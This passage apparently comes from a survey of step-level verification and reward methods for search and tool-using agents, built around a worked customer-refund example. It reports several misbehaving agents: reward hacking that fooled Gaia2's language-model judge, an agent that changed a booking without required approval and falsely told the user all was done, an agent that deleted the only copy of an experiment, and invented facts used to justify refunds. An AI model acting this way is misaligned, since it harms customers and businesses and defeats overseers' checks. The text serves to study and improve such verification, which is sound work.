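Gui and colleagues trained two models on MuSiQue and tested them on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. All three datasets included unanswerable questions. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, they made questions unanswerable by removing a necessary document, then discarded those that a model could still answer in at least one of 32 attempts. The baselines included CRaFT, which trains models to imitate answers and refusals, and FSPO and KnowRL, which reward factual reasoning. TruthRL uses outcome rewards of +1 for correct answers, −1 for hallucinations and 0 otherwise.

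| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, correct | Llama-3.1-8B, hallucinated | Qwen2.5-7B, correct | Qwen2.5-7B, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| CRaFT | 57.1% | 10.4% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| FSPO | 73.0% | 11.8% | 66.0% | 18.3% |
| KnowRL | 78.7% | 17.7% | 75.8% | 20.1% |
| GRPO | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| TruthRL | 81.2% | 13.1% | 82.2% | 9.3% |
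| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The paper reports that FaithRL produced 4.7 percentage points fewer hallucinations and 1.6 points more correct responses than GRPO and TruthRL, averaged over both baselines and both models. The gain in correctness comes from Llama, since the three methods are nearly equal on Qwen. Compared with TruthRL alone, which also discourages guessing, FaithRL reduced hallucinations by 2.7 points on average.

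Most of the reduction in hallucinations seems to come from the outcome reward. On Qwen, changing only that reward lowered the hallucination rate from GRPO's 14.4% to 8.8%, but also lowered correctness from 82.8% to 79.8%. Adding the step factor lowered hallucinations further to 7.3% and raised correctness to 82.4%. Combining the step factor with the original outcome reward worked less well than changing the outcome reward alone, with 12.0% of answers hallucinated and 77.8% correct. Step-level credit therefore helped mainly by recovering correct answers lost under the more cautious outcome reward. The whole method used only 13.7% more GPU time than GRPO.

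The effect on the reasoning was larger. During training on MuSiQue, the share of Qwen's steps that the evidence supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5% with FaithRL, while GRPO and TruthRL brought no meaningful improvement. Outside the training domain, the paper reports a gain of 6.5 points over GRPO. On GSM8K, the supported share was 74.1% with FaithRL and 67.5% with GRPO, and on the harder MATH500 it was 52.3% and 45.2%. "Supported" means something different on these two benchmarks, because the verifier compared each sentence with a reference solution instead of documents.

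The share of supported steps can rise because a model makes better claims or because it writes less filler, particularly if plans count as unsupported. The GSM8K counts suggest that less filler, or at least shorter reasoning, contributed to the rise. FaithRL's solutions contained somewhat fewer supported steps than GRPO's (3,584 compared with 3,867) and far fewer unsupported ones (1,254 compared with 1,861). Even with fewer steps, FaithRL solved more of the problems (86.9% compared with 72.3%). A larger share of its steps matched the evidence, but these counts cannot show whether the supported steps produced the answers.

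### What the evidence set takes for granted

FaithRL's theory assumes that the available knowledge base contains enough information to answer every question correctly. Records often lack that information, as the out-of-date membership list did.

Another assumption is that each question has only one minimal evidence set. Designers of multi-hop benchmarks try to ensure this by building each question around a single chain of facts. In the refund task, however, either the membership list or a recent renewal receipt might prove that the customer is a member. If the annotation contained only the list, an agent that relied on the receipt could lose credit for a sound step. To avoid this, annotators would have to list every acceptable source in advance, or specify the facts to be proved and accept any reliable source for them.

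The theory also assumes that using the right evidence determines whether the answer is correct. Gui and colleagues tested this on 39,876 MuSiQue questions, with a language model as judge. Before training, Qwen used all the required evidence in 10,288 attempts and answered 72.9% of them correctly. After training, it did so in 15,392 attempts and answered 91.2% correctly. In attempts whose steps all stayed within the evidence, Qwen avoided hallucinated answers 89.5% of the time before training and 96.1% after. Gui and colleagues describe their assumptions as more than 80% valid, but they average the results before and after training, which overstates how often using all the required evidence leads to a correct answer when training starts.

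In the same test, the share of supported steps rose over training, but the number of attempts in which every step stayed within the evidence fell from 14,355 to 10,208. The two measurements use different checks, and an untrained model may pass the stricter one more often simply by claiming less. Still, a model can improve its average step without producing more attempts that are sound from beginning to end.

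### The other FaithRL

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* appeared in February 2026, the same month as Gui and colleagues' paper. Its method has the same name as theirs but needs no annotated evidence set. Instead, a classifier called HHEM-2.1 checks each sentence of the reasoning against the whole supplied text.

| | FaithRL, Gui and colleagues (α = 0) | FaithRL, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* |
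|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the check | Annotated minimal set | Whole supplied text |
| Unsupported step, correct answer | No credit | Reward of −1 |
| Supported step, wrong answer | No penalty | Reward of −1, as for every other step |
| True but useless step | No credit | Smaller reward if it repeats an earlier sentence |

The second method gives the invented membership in Run B a negative reward, which Gui and colleagues' factor cannot do. But its direct reward also penalises the sound lookups in Run C. A resampling procedure partly corrects this. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, the system cuts the attempt just before it and has the model continue from there. Suppose it cuts Run C before the misreading, and the new continuation ends in a refund. If the original and new versions have total rewards of −1 and +1, the lookups they share receive the average, 0. The misreading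 receives −1 and its replacement +1, so the method learns by comparing the two directly at the point where the reasoning went wrong.

The method penalises useless sentences only when they repeat earlier ones. It deducts 0.2 for a supported sentence that closely resembles an earlier one, and more if the model keeps returning to the same point. This is meant to discourage the model from piling up safe statements and citations. A single sentence about the headset's warranty would escape the deduction because it is new. The verifier has no annotated set and does not compare sentences with the question, so it cannot recognise that the sentence is irrelevant.

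The paper gives better evidence than Gui and colleagues do that training can make reasoning better supported, because a different model, Qwen3-32B, judged the results. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the new method lowered the share of unsupported sentences on NewsQA from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was correct, and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. As ordinary GRPO training continued, more final answers had support, but fewer chains of thought were free of unsupported sentences. The new method also raised the model's average answer accuracy over five datasets to 62.3, compared with 54.3 without resampling and 38.7 with GRPO.

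The researchers also tested whether unsupported sentences do harm when the answer is right. They took such sentences from successful attempts and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of these questions. This figure overstates the general risk, because the researchers generated five questions for each case and kept the one that produced the most errors. Still, it shows that an unsupported sentence that was harmless for one question can cause a wrong answer to another.

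### Scores for steps or for whole attempts

These methods differ from GRPO in both what they reward and where they assign the reward. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences. Its models answer medical questions by searching for evidence, and a judge model scores their steps against 15 yes-or-no criteria that clinicians helped to write. The criteria follow five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the conclusion. The judge applies only the criteria that suit each step. It scores a search on how well the model seeks evidence, and a step that follows a search on how well the model appraises and applies the results.

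As in DM-PRM, the method adds a weighted step score to the outcome advantage. It standardises each score against steps from other attempts where the model had seen similar evidence. For comparison, the researchers gave the model one process score for the entire attempt, and repeated the experiment with models first trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks.

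| Rewards | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B after imitation | 4B after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Outcome and whole-attempt process score | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Outcome and step-level process scores | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Scoring the whole attempt on the same kind of criteria brought almost no benefit, and it made results worse after imitation training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to misplaced credit, since an early search is rewarded or penalized for everything that follows, including an appraisal it did not determine. Comparing similar steps with one another helped little when each step still received the whole attempt's score. After imitation training, the advantage of step-level scores shrank to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger, so models can also learn some of the same things from good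 examples.

Reasoning scores also rose. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the appraisal score increased from 26.1 before training to 36.4 with whole-attempt scoring and 48.5 with step-level scoring. An increase would be expected, since the training criteria also define the test, and the paper warns that models may learn to satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims. The step score has a weight of only 0.05. An unsupported step that scored two standard deviations below its peers would lose 0.1, too little to reverse an outcome advantage of +1. The step score probably has the most influence when all attempts at a question succeed or all fail.

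In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) avoid this problem by comparing alternative next steps directly. They had a language model, QwQ-32B, label the steps of 31,728 search attempts, then trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier on the labels. The verifier writes a short explanation, then gives a single verdict on both the logic of the step and its grounding in the retrieved documents. Steps that follow a wrong one can still be judged correct, since a search agent can recover by issuing a better query. On a sample of 500 steps, QwQ-32B's labels agreed with those of Claude Opus 4.7 at a kappa of 0.61 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which is respectable but leaves many labels in dispute.

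During training, the system builds a tree of possible continuations and ranks steps that branch from the same point by

V(s) = Q̄(s) + α r̂(s)

Here, Q̄ is the average value of what follows the step, r̂ is the verifier's verdict of 0 or 1, and α is a weight unrelated to FaithRL's α. DPO then trains on the resulting pairs of better and worse steps. Suppose the continuations give the invented membership in Run B a value of 1.00 and a real lookup 0.875, as in the earlier example of an occasional technical failure. With α = 0.5, correct verdicts of 1 for the lookup and 0 for the invented membership would raise the lookup's score to 1.375 and leave the other at 1.00. The training pair would then favour the lookup, even though the invented membership leads to success more often.

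With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method's answers exactly matched the reference answers for 34.5% of questions on average across five benchmarks, compared with 32.0% for Search-R1. Without the verifier's verdicts, the average fell to 32.7%, so judging the steps added about 1.8 percentage points. The answers improved, but Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the trained agent's steps had become better supported.

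Their comparison of verifiers is more directly relevant to evidence support. When they used a mathematics PRM to pick the best of up to 128 search attempts, its choices got worse as the number of candidates grew, and were often worse than a majority vote. The researchers think this happens because such a PRM checks whether reasoning is coherent but not whether the documents support it, so more candidates give it more chances to choose one that is fluent but made up. Weighting the votes with their own verifier raised the answer score on HotpotQA from 54.6 to 59.5. Step labels from mathematics are therefore a poor substitute for labels that take the documents into account.

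### Agents without annotated evidence

Few agents work on tasks that come with a list of the necessary facts. A developer can instead have a language model judge each step against the retrieved documents, as Kim and colleagues do. Two other papers from autumn 2026 try to avoid using a judge.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) infers which facts matter from the attempts that contain them. Its agent, FactAgent, records facts from its searches in a separate store. After a group of attempts, the system clusters facts that mean the same thing, with checks to keep different numbers or negated statements apart. If a cluster C appears in N attempts, of which S succeeded, its estimated success rate and its value are

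P(C) = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1)

V(C) = P(C) − success rate of the whole group

The added constants keep one lucky success from producing an estimate of 100%. An agent earns a reward when its store gains a cluster with a positive value, and a fifth of that reward goes to the search that found the fact. The agent earns nothing for repeating a fact because each cluster counts only once.

If the agents in the four refund runs recorded their claims in this way, the values would be as follows. The group's success rate is 0.5.

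| Recorded fact | Runs | P(C) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members have 60 days | A | 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 | +0.25 |
| The customer is a member | A, B, C | 2.5 / 4 = 0.625 | +0.125 |
| Members have only 30 days | C | 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 | −0.25 |
| No order under this email address | D | 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 | −0.25 |

The method identifies the correct rule and the misreading without any annotation, and it gives the membership a positive value even though Run C failed. But Run B's invented membership is in the same cluster as the memberships that Runs A and C looked up, so it gets the same value. The true report of an empty search gets the same value as the misread rule. FactAgent is supposed to record only what its searches return, but the reward does not check this. The estimates measure a fact's association with success, so they are closer to a measure of progress than of support by evidence.

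The method works well for training successful agents. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 51.2% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for the best baseline and 40.5% for the same agent trained without fact rewards. On multi-hop questions, the rewards raised accuracy from 31.4% to 45.8%. Part of this gain offsets a weakness in the design, because the agent sees only its fact store and the latest search result and so forgets any facts it doesn't learn to record. Search-R1, which keeps the whole history and learns from outcomes, reached 43.2%. With fact rewards, the share of necessary facts that the agent recorded also rose by nearly 40% relative to the start of training, while outcome rewards produced no clear rise.

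GraphRail, in contrast, checks whether the documents support the reasoning. It compares the question, documents and reasoning with one another and combines the results into six diagnoses, which apply to the refund task as follows.

| Diagnosis | What the comparison finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The reasoning agrees with the documents | The membership in Run A |
| Unsupported | The reasoning supplies a value that no document contains | The membership in Run B |
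| Conflict | The reasoning and a document give different values | The 30-day limit for members in Run C |
| Unused | A document supplies the value, but the reasoning ignores it | An agent retrieves the membership list and never mentions it |
| Open | The reasoning raises the question without answering it | "I still need to check the membership" |
| Missing | Neither the documents nor the reasoning address the point | The purchase date in Run D |

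GraphRail's diagnoses would make a more informative reward than a single verdict. FaithRL's verifier fails any sentence that only states a plan, while GraphRail marks the point as open, so a developer could choose not to penalise the step. GraphRail also needs no correct answer, because its program compares the reasoning with the documents and leaves unknown values blank.

GraphRail's accuracy is a bigger concern. On Search-R1's HotpotQA attempts, it caught 96.0% of the flawed ones, compared with 56.2% for GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. But only 58.1% of the attempts it flagged were flawed, compared with 82.8% for the judge. Jeon and colleagues' analysis found errors in 54.8% of these attempts. If the same labels apply, GraphRail flagged about 190 of the 226 sound attempts. The paper's preferred measure, F6, gives recall so much weight that flagging every attempt would score 97.8 on HotpotQA, above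 GraphRail's 94.3. Flagging every attempt would also outscore GraphRail on the other two datasets. High recall is useful if a person reviews the flagged attempts, but using these verdicts as a reward would penalise many sound attempts.

Matching will probably always raise some false alarms, because a valid inference, such as "45 days is within the limit", may have no counterpart in any document. Paraphrases can also cause false alarms. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a different verifier, which uses no generative model. It arranges verdicts in a graph. The verdicts come from a small entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. On 390 answers that stayed close to their sources, this verifier found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model, and raised fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries that paraphrased their sources, because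 the entailment model treated paraphrases as unsupported. A model trained against such a verifier could learn to copy its sources instead of reasoning from them.

Jeon and colleagues have used GraphRail's diagnoses to advise agents during a task, but have not used GraphRail as a training reward. After each search, the system adds a fixed message, for example that a claim needs reconsidering or that more evidence is needed. With this advice, Search-R1's accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 38.8% to as much as 46.4%. But an agent using the ReAct format, which separates reasoning, actions and observations more rigidly, got worse on two of the three datasets. The researchers suggest that this format mixed the advice with the retrieved evidence and left the agent less room to act on the advice.

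## Checking tool calls

When a search agent's reasoning contains an unsupported claim, the worst result is usually a bad answer. An agent that can issue refunds may act on such a claim and pay out money before a verifier marks the step as wrong. Tool calls are in one respect easier to check than reasoning, because a call has a fixed structure and leaves a record of its effects. But a call can be faulty in several independent ways, and a check for one fault often misses the others.

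### The parts of a tool call

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts a tool call as correct if the agent selects the right tool, supplies valid arguments and makes the call at an appropriate point in the run. It gives partial credit for the right tool with the wrong arguments. This makes sense for a search, where a wrong argument only wastes a turn, but less sense for a refund, where refunding the wrong customer's order is worse than doing nothing. The definition also doesn't cover whether the agent had permission to make the call, or how it interprets the tool's response.

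A fuller check has five parts. For example, the shop's refund tool might take an order number, an amount and a reason code such as "late return, member".

| Part | Question for the refund task | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Does every argument have a value of the right type? | A date in place of the order number |
| Tool | Does this tool do what the task needs? | The agent orders a replacement headset |
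| Arguments | Does every value come from the conversation, the records or the rules? | The code "member" in Run B |
| Permission | Do the shop's rules allow this refund? | A refund to a non-member after 45 days |
| Reading of the result | Does the agent's next step follow from what the tool returned? | The misread rules in Run C |

A program can check the format against the tool's declaration without knowing anything about the customer. Checking whether the tool suits the request usually takes a model judge or a reference solution. The argument check compares the call's values with the record. In Run B, the order number and the amount come from the order lookup, but the reason code "member" has no source, so the call fails the check. If the shop had designed its tool without a reason code, every argument would have a source, and the invented membership would matter only for whether the call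 was permitted.

Checking whether a refund is permitted can mean checking whether the rules allow it, given the facts, or whether the agent had established that they do. If the access rules exist as a program that can read the membership list, the program can determine exactly whether the rules allow the refund. It would approve the refund in Run B because the customer is a member, even though the agent had not established that the rules allowed it. A shop that only wants to protect its money needs the first check. A developer who wants an agent to look things up, including where no such program exists, has to train on the second.

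The lookups in Run C are all correct, but the agent misread the rules it retrieved. In Run D, the agent made a similar mistake when it treated an empty search as proof that no refund was due. Such mistakes are common. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) sorted the failed runs of 14 models on simulated business tasks into four categories. On average, 79.9% of the failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had succeeded. The figure probably overstates how often this was the main problem, because the procedure assigned a run to another category only if this one did not apply.

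### Before and after execution

The first four checks need only the call and the record so far, so they can run before the surrounding software executes the call. They have to run first for refunds, sent emails and deleted files, because finding the fault afterwards doesn't undo the action. Checking first matters most for the choice of tool, the arguments and permission, since a malformed call normally fails by itself and does no harm. Lookups can usually be checked afterwards, but if an agent opens the wrong customer's record and reads out the address, the disclosure can't be undone.

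*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. The deletion was well formed and did free up space, so checking only the call's format and the choice of tool would not have caught the mistake. To prevent it, a check before execution would have had to require evidence that nobody needed the files.

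Other checks, such as whether the call had its intended effect, need the tool's result. The refund tool might return an error or a notice that the payment awaits approval. If the agent then tells the customer the money is on its way, it has misread the result.

Some verifiers need to see the steps that follow a tool call as well as its result. *GPRM* (2026) presents a process reward model that checks whether a step is logically valid, whether it still serves the task, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. The system must therefore extend a candidate action into a complete run before scoring it. In a simulated shop this takes only computation, but in a real shop the system would have issued a refund before scoring that action.

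### What annotators found in agents' steps

The best evidence on faults in individual tool steps comes from AgentProcessBench, which Fan and colleagues published in March 2026. They took 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks and had five models attempt every task, which produced 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps. Human experts labelled each step +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral) or −1 (incorrect or dependent on an uncorrected mistake).

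Two experts labelled each trajectory independently. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps (kappa 0.767) and settled the rest by discussion. The experts could consult labels from three language models, which might have influenced them. To test this, a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without those labels and matched the original labels on 84.06% of the steps. The influence therefore seems modest, though the test can't separate it from ordinary disagreement between the two groups.

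| Source of tasks | Incorrect steps in successful runs | Incorrect steps in failed runs | Steps per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 64.6% | 2.7 |
| GAIA (research on the web) | 12.4% | 62.6% | 4.0 |
| BFCL (series of function calls) | 3.8% | 31.9% | 11.5 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 8.0% | 48.0% | 12.6 |

Among successful runs, those on HotpotQA have the highest share of incorrect steps, but they are so short that they average only about 0.4 incorrect steps each, compared with about one for the customer-service runs.

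The faults also differ between tasks. On HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors occur at the first step, often because the call is malformed or the agent has no workable plan for its search. On τ²-Bench, the first error tends to come later, when the agent breaks one of the company's rules or misunderstands a new request. A format check would therefore catch a fair number of errors in search tasks but few in customer service, where it matters more whether the call is permitted.

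A high share of correct steps can be misleading. The smallest of the five models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It gave up early on hard tasks, so it had less time to make mistakes. Training on the share of correct steps alone could teach an agent to give up early too.

### How well models judge tool steps

Fan and colleagues then had 20 language models label the same trajectories. The best, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning on, agreed with the human labels on 81.6% of the steps. On the stricter measure, where the judge must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none, it was right for 65.8% of the trajectories.

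The propagation rule helps explain the gap. Suppose an agent makes an error at step 4 of a 12-step run and never corrects it, but the judge first flags a problem at step 6. The judge has labelled 10 of the 12 steps correctly, a step accuracy of 83%, but has failed to locate the error. If its labels are used to decide whether to block a refund, flagging the error two steps late can be as bad as missing it.

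Step accuracy also overstates how well the models judge steps, because most steps are correct. Based on the published shares and run lengths, a judge that labelled every step +1 would score about 63% overall and about 77% on BFCL. Most of the 20 models scored lower than that on BFCL. An accuracy of 75% on BFCL is therefore not evidence of skill, although the models were still more useful than a judge that never flags a bad step.

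The best proprietary judge and the best open judge both erred towards approval, giving +1 too often, and the open judge did so more. In training, this bias would reward some of the faults that step scores are supposed to remove.

Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the judges most often mistook them for correct ones. Fan and colleagues point out that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent uses or ignores what it found. Under its instructions, however, the judge may use only the information available at that point. The label also depends on earlier steps. The empty search in Run D was neutral, but a second identical search would deserve −1 for repeating a failed action.

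A judge can also help without any training by choosing among several attempts. Fan and colleagues tested this on GAIA with eight attempts per question. A judge could pick the first attempt it believed successful, pick the one with the highest share of correct steps, or combine the two by using step scores to choose among the attempts it believed successful. The last column shows the combined method when the judge scored each step independently, without propagating errors.

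| Judge | Verdict on the result | Share of correct steps | Combined | Combined, no propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% | 52.8% |

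Adding step scores to the verdict on the result improved all five judges, by 1.9 to 15.0 percentage points. Step scores alone helped the two weaker judges and slightly hurt the three stronger ones. All five did worse with the number of correct steps than with the share of steps that were correct, probably because a count favours long runs, as summed rewards do in training. A majority vote without any judge reached 49.1%. With the combined method, three of the five judges beat that figure and DeepSeek-V3.2 matched it.

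The differences are less certain than they look, because the test seems to have had only 53 questions (all the percentages are multiples of 1/53). The gain from 56.6% to 64.2% would then be four questions. Removing the propagation rule lowered the same judge's score by seven questions and Gemini's by three, but raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning by two. Fan and colleagues conclude that propagating errors helps if the judge can reliably recognise which later steps depend on a mistake. Even the best method scored well below 77.4%, the share of questions that at least one of the eight attempts answered correctly.

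These tests date from early 2026, but newer judges also miss most first mistakes in longer runs. In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues released Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 longer trajectories, and tested six judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best located the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Run length may explain these low rates, so they don't show that judges have become worse. Runs of these two kinds average about 30 steps in the underlying collection, and on AgentProcessBench the rate of locating errors was 11 to 22 percentage points lower for the longest quarter of trajectories. Results on short runs are therefore a poor guide to how judges perform on long ones.

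Training improves a verifier more than size does. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier, on human labels, and it located mistakes better than all six judges. When Scout chose among an agent's attempts, success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a smaller gain on Terminal-Bench V2, from 83.1% to 86.5% with five attempts per task. Always choosing the best attempt would have given 92.1%.

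### Comparing each action with an expert's

A developer who has a good solution to each task can score a tool step more simply by comparing it with that solution, called the reference trajectory. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), which studies how agents can weigh candidate tool calls, uses this approach in two of its baselines. Its version of ToolRL rewards valid tools, valid arguments and agreement with the reference trajectory. Its version of StepTool gives feedback at each step on whether the agent selected the reference tool or moved towards the reference trajectory.

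He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, published in May, take the comparison further. Their models solve mathematics problems with the help of a Python interpreter. The researchers cut each expert solution into steps and turn every step into a separate exercise. The model sees the problem and everything the expert had done up to that point, then writes its own reasoning and its next action. The reward is

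r = (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0) × similarity(a, a*)

where a is the model's action and a* the expert's. Similarity is 2M / (|a| + |a*|), with M the number of characters in matching stretches of text and |a| the length of an action in characters. GRPO then compares several attempts at the same step.

Starting every exercise from the expert's history solves the problem of Run C, where a later misreading lowered the credit for a sound lookup, because each step is scored separately from those that follow. The method would also catch the error in Run B, since an agent that goes straight to the refund where the expert looks up the membership would write a very different call and score low.

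However, text similarity is a crude measure of whether two actions are equivalent. If the expert writes `refund(order=4417)` and the agent writes `refund(order=4471)`, 17 of the 18 characters match, so the agent scores 0.94 for refunding the wrong order. If the expert tests `45 <= 60` and the agent tests `60 >= 45`, the agent scores only 0.25, even though the two conditions mean the same thing. GRPO compares scores within a group, so the call with the wrong order number would still rank below an exact match, but it would rank above a correct call phrased differently.

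He and colleagues deliberately leave the reasoning unscored so that the model can learn its own way of reaching the right action. But the advantage applies to the reasoning tokens as well as the action, so training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a matching action, including any unsupported claims.

Accuracy rose on most tests. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 70.4% to 84.7% on MATH500 and from 38.5% to 48.8% on OlympiadBench, but fell from 68.1% to 64.0% on AMC23. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 30.0% on AIME 2025. The paper's most striking gain, from 3.2% to 40.4% on AIME 2024, came mostly from imitating the expert solutions, which had already brought the model to 38.3%. The experiments include no version trained on outcome rewards from the same starting point, so they don't show how much of the later gains came from scoring steps. They also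 don't involve customers, rules or payments.

### Comparing only the actions that change something

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone with apps for email, calendars, shopping and other tasks. It separates tools that only read information from tools that write, meaning that they change something, and it checks only the write actions. An agent may read as much as it likes, but its write actions must match a reference, which is the shortest sequence of write actions that completes the task.

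The verifier first checks that the agent used each write tool as many times as the reference does. It then goes through the reference actions in order of their dependencies and looks for a matching agent action for each. If any reference action has no match, the agent fails. Identifiers, such as the number of the email the agent replies to, must match exactly, while a language model compares free text, such as the body of a message. An action that depends on another must come after it, but independent actions may come in any order. Where timing matters, the agent must act no more than 5 seconds before or 25 seconds after the expected time.

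On 450 hand-labelled trajectories, this verifier agreed with the human label 98% of the time, and 99% of the trajectories it accepted were correct. A language model that judged the trajectories without these rules agreed 72% of the time, and only 53% of those it accepted were correct, so the exact checks evidently matter. Agents trained against an early version of the verifier still learned to hack the reward by writing text that misled its language-model component, until the researchers added a check on the text's style.

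In the refund task, the reference might contain one refund with the right order number and one message to the customer. Runs C and D would fail because they contain no refund. Runs A and B would both pass, because the membership lookup only reads information and the verifier ignores it. The agent can therefore explore freely, but it can also skip the lookup without being penalized. Froger and colleagues present action-level checks as a basis for finer credit assignment, but the verifier returns a single success or failure for each turn of the conversation. To credit single actions, a developer would have to use the individual matches.

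Both methods can penalize valid alternatives. Anthropic's engineers raised this objection to fixed sequences of tool calls, and it applies most strongly to DeepTool, where even a different variable name lowers the score. Gaia2 avoids much of the problem by ignoring lookups and allowing independent actions in any order, but it is still based on the assumption that no two write actions are equivalent. If the reference uses the Chats app, an agent that sends the same message through the Messages app fails. The shop would have the same problem if it let customers choose between store credit and a refund to their card.

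Froger and colleagues address this objection by writing tasks that leave little room for choice. This works for a benchmark, and the verifier accepted 95% of the runs that people had judged successful. It works less well for real customers' requests, which seldom specify which app to use. Methods that score estimated progress, such as AgentPRM and DM-PRM, avoid the objection because they need no reference, but they would also credit the guess in Run B.

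### Checking the final state instead

A developer can also ignore the agent's steps and check only the records it leaves behind. For Microsoft's ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues built 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and internal support, in which an agent talks to a simulated user and works with a copy of a company's databases. When the conversation ends, a program compares the databases with the expected state. The agent passes only if it made every required change and no others.

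Comparing databases catches failures that inspecting the calls would miss. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 80.9% of them, the agent had made at least one call that changes something and had ended the conversation cleanly. In 67.2%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. The database comparison found wrong values in 77.6% of the failures and unintended extra changes in 43.3%. Li and colleagues deliberately chose weak signals, so the figures aren't evidence against a careful verifier of steps, but they do show that valid calls and a clean ending are little evidence that the agent succeeded.

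Froger and colleagues prefer checking the sequence of write actions to checking the final state, because the sequence also shows mistakes that the agent later corrected. If an agent adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then fixes it, the final state is the same as if the agent had got it right the first time. Such a mistake hardly matters in a calendar, but it does when the agent emails the wrong customer. They also find that sequences of actions are easier for people to write and read than differences between two database states.

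Checking the final state does not fully avoid the objection about alternatives either. Each ThinkingBox task has one accepted end state, and the researchers excluded requests with several defensible outcomes. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the program also does not check what the agent tells the user, so an agent can pass even if it wrongly describes a correct change.

Run B would also pass, because its refund leaves the same records as Run A's. Training in such an environment might not discourage the guess even indirectly. The simulated users are instructed to state only facts from their task description, and the benchmark does not test agents against people who misremember, so an agent that believes whatever customers say about their membership would seldom lose reward for it.

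Final-state rewards can still teach an agent to obey rules if breaking them shows in the final state. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a Microsoft post from November, describes a traveller who wants to exchange a suite for a cheaper room in a $1,450 booking. The rules require a manager's approval first. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveller everything was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking and the payments untouched in all 20 attempts. Across the benchmark, the number of tasks it passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

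No verifier scored individual steps during this training. The unapproved change altered the booking, so comparing the records revealed it, and GRPO made such changes less likely. The agent could make these mistakes safely because every attempt ran on its own copy of the data. In a real hotel, the same comparison would find the unapproved change only after the refund had gone out, so the check for approval would still have to run before the tool call.

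## Checking code and what happens when it runs

Many agents have a tool that runs any program they write, so one tool call can contain dozens of decisions. The program may be a calculation that supports a step of reasoning, as when the refund agent works out how many days have passed since a customer's purchase. It may also be the product itself, as when a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in the shop's refund software, and then it has to be right for inputs nobody has tried yet, not just for one customer. Researchers often treat execution as the most reliable source of feedback because it shows exactly what the code does with a given input, but a program can do exactly what its author wrote and still give the wrong answer.

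### A calculation that runs and is wrong

Suppose the headset, bought on 2 March, arrived on 20 March, and the shop counts its return period from the date of purchase. The agent writes this program:

```python
from datetime import date
start = date(2026, 3, 20)
request = date(2026, 4, 16)
days = (request - start).days
print(days)
```

The code prints 27 rather than the correct 45 because the agent copied the delivery date from the order record instead of the purchase date. This customer is a member and has 60 days, so the agent still issues the right refund and earns the full outcome reward. With a customer who is not a member, the same mistake would make the request appear to be within the 30-day limit, and the agent would issue a refund that the rules forbid.

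| Check | What it establishes | Result for this program |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text is valid Python | Passes |
| Running without error | No operation failed on these inputs | Passes |
| Assertion on an intermediate value | A condition that somebody wrote down holds | `days >= 0` passes; `start == purchase_date` fails |
| Unit tests | The code gives the expected output for chosen inputs | Any test of the date subtraction passes |
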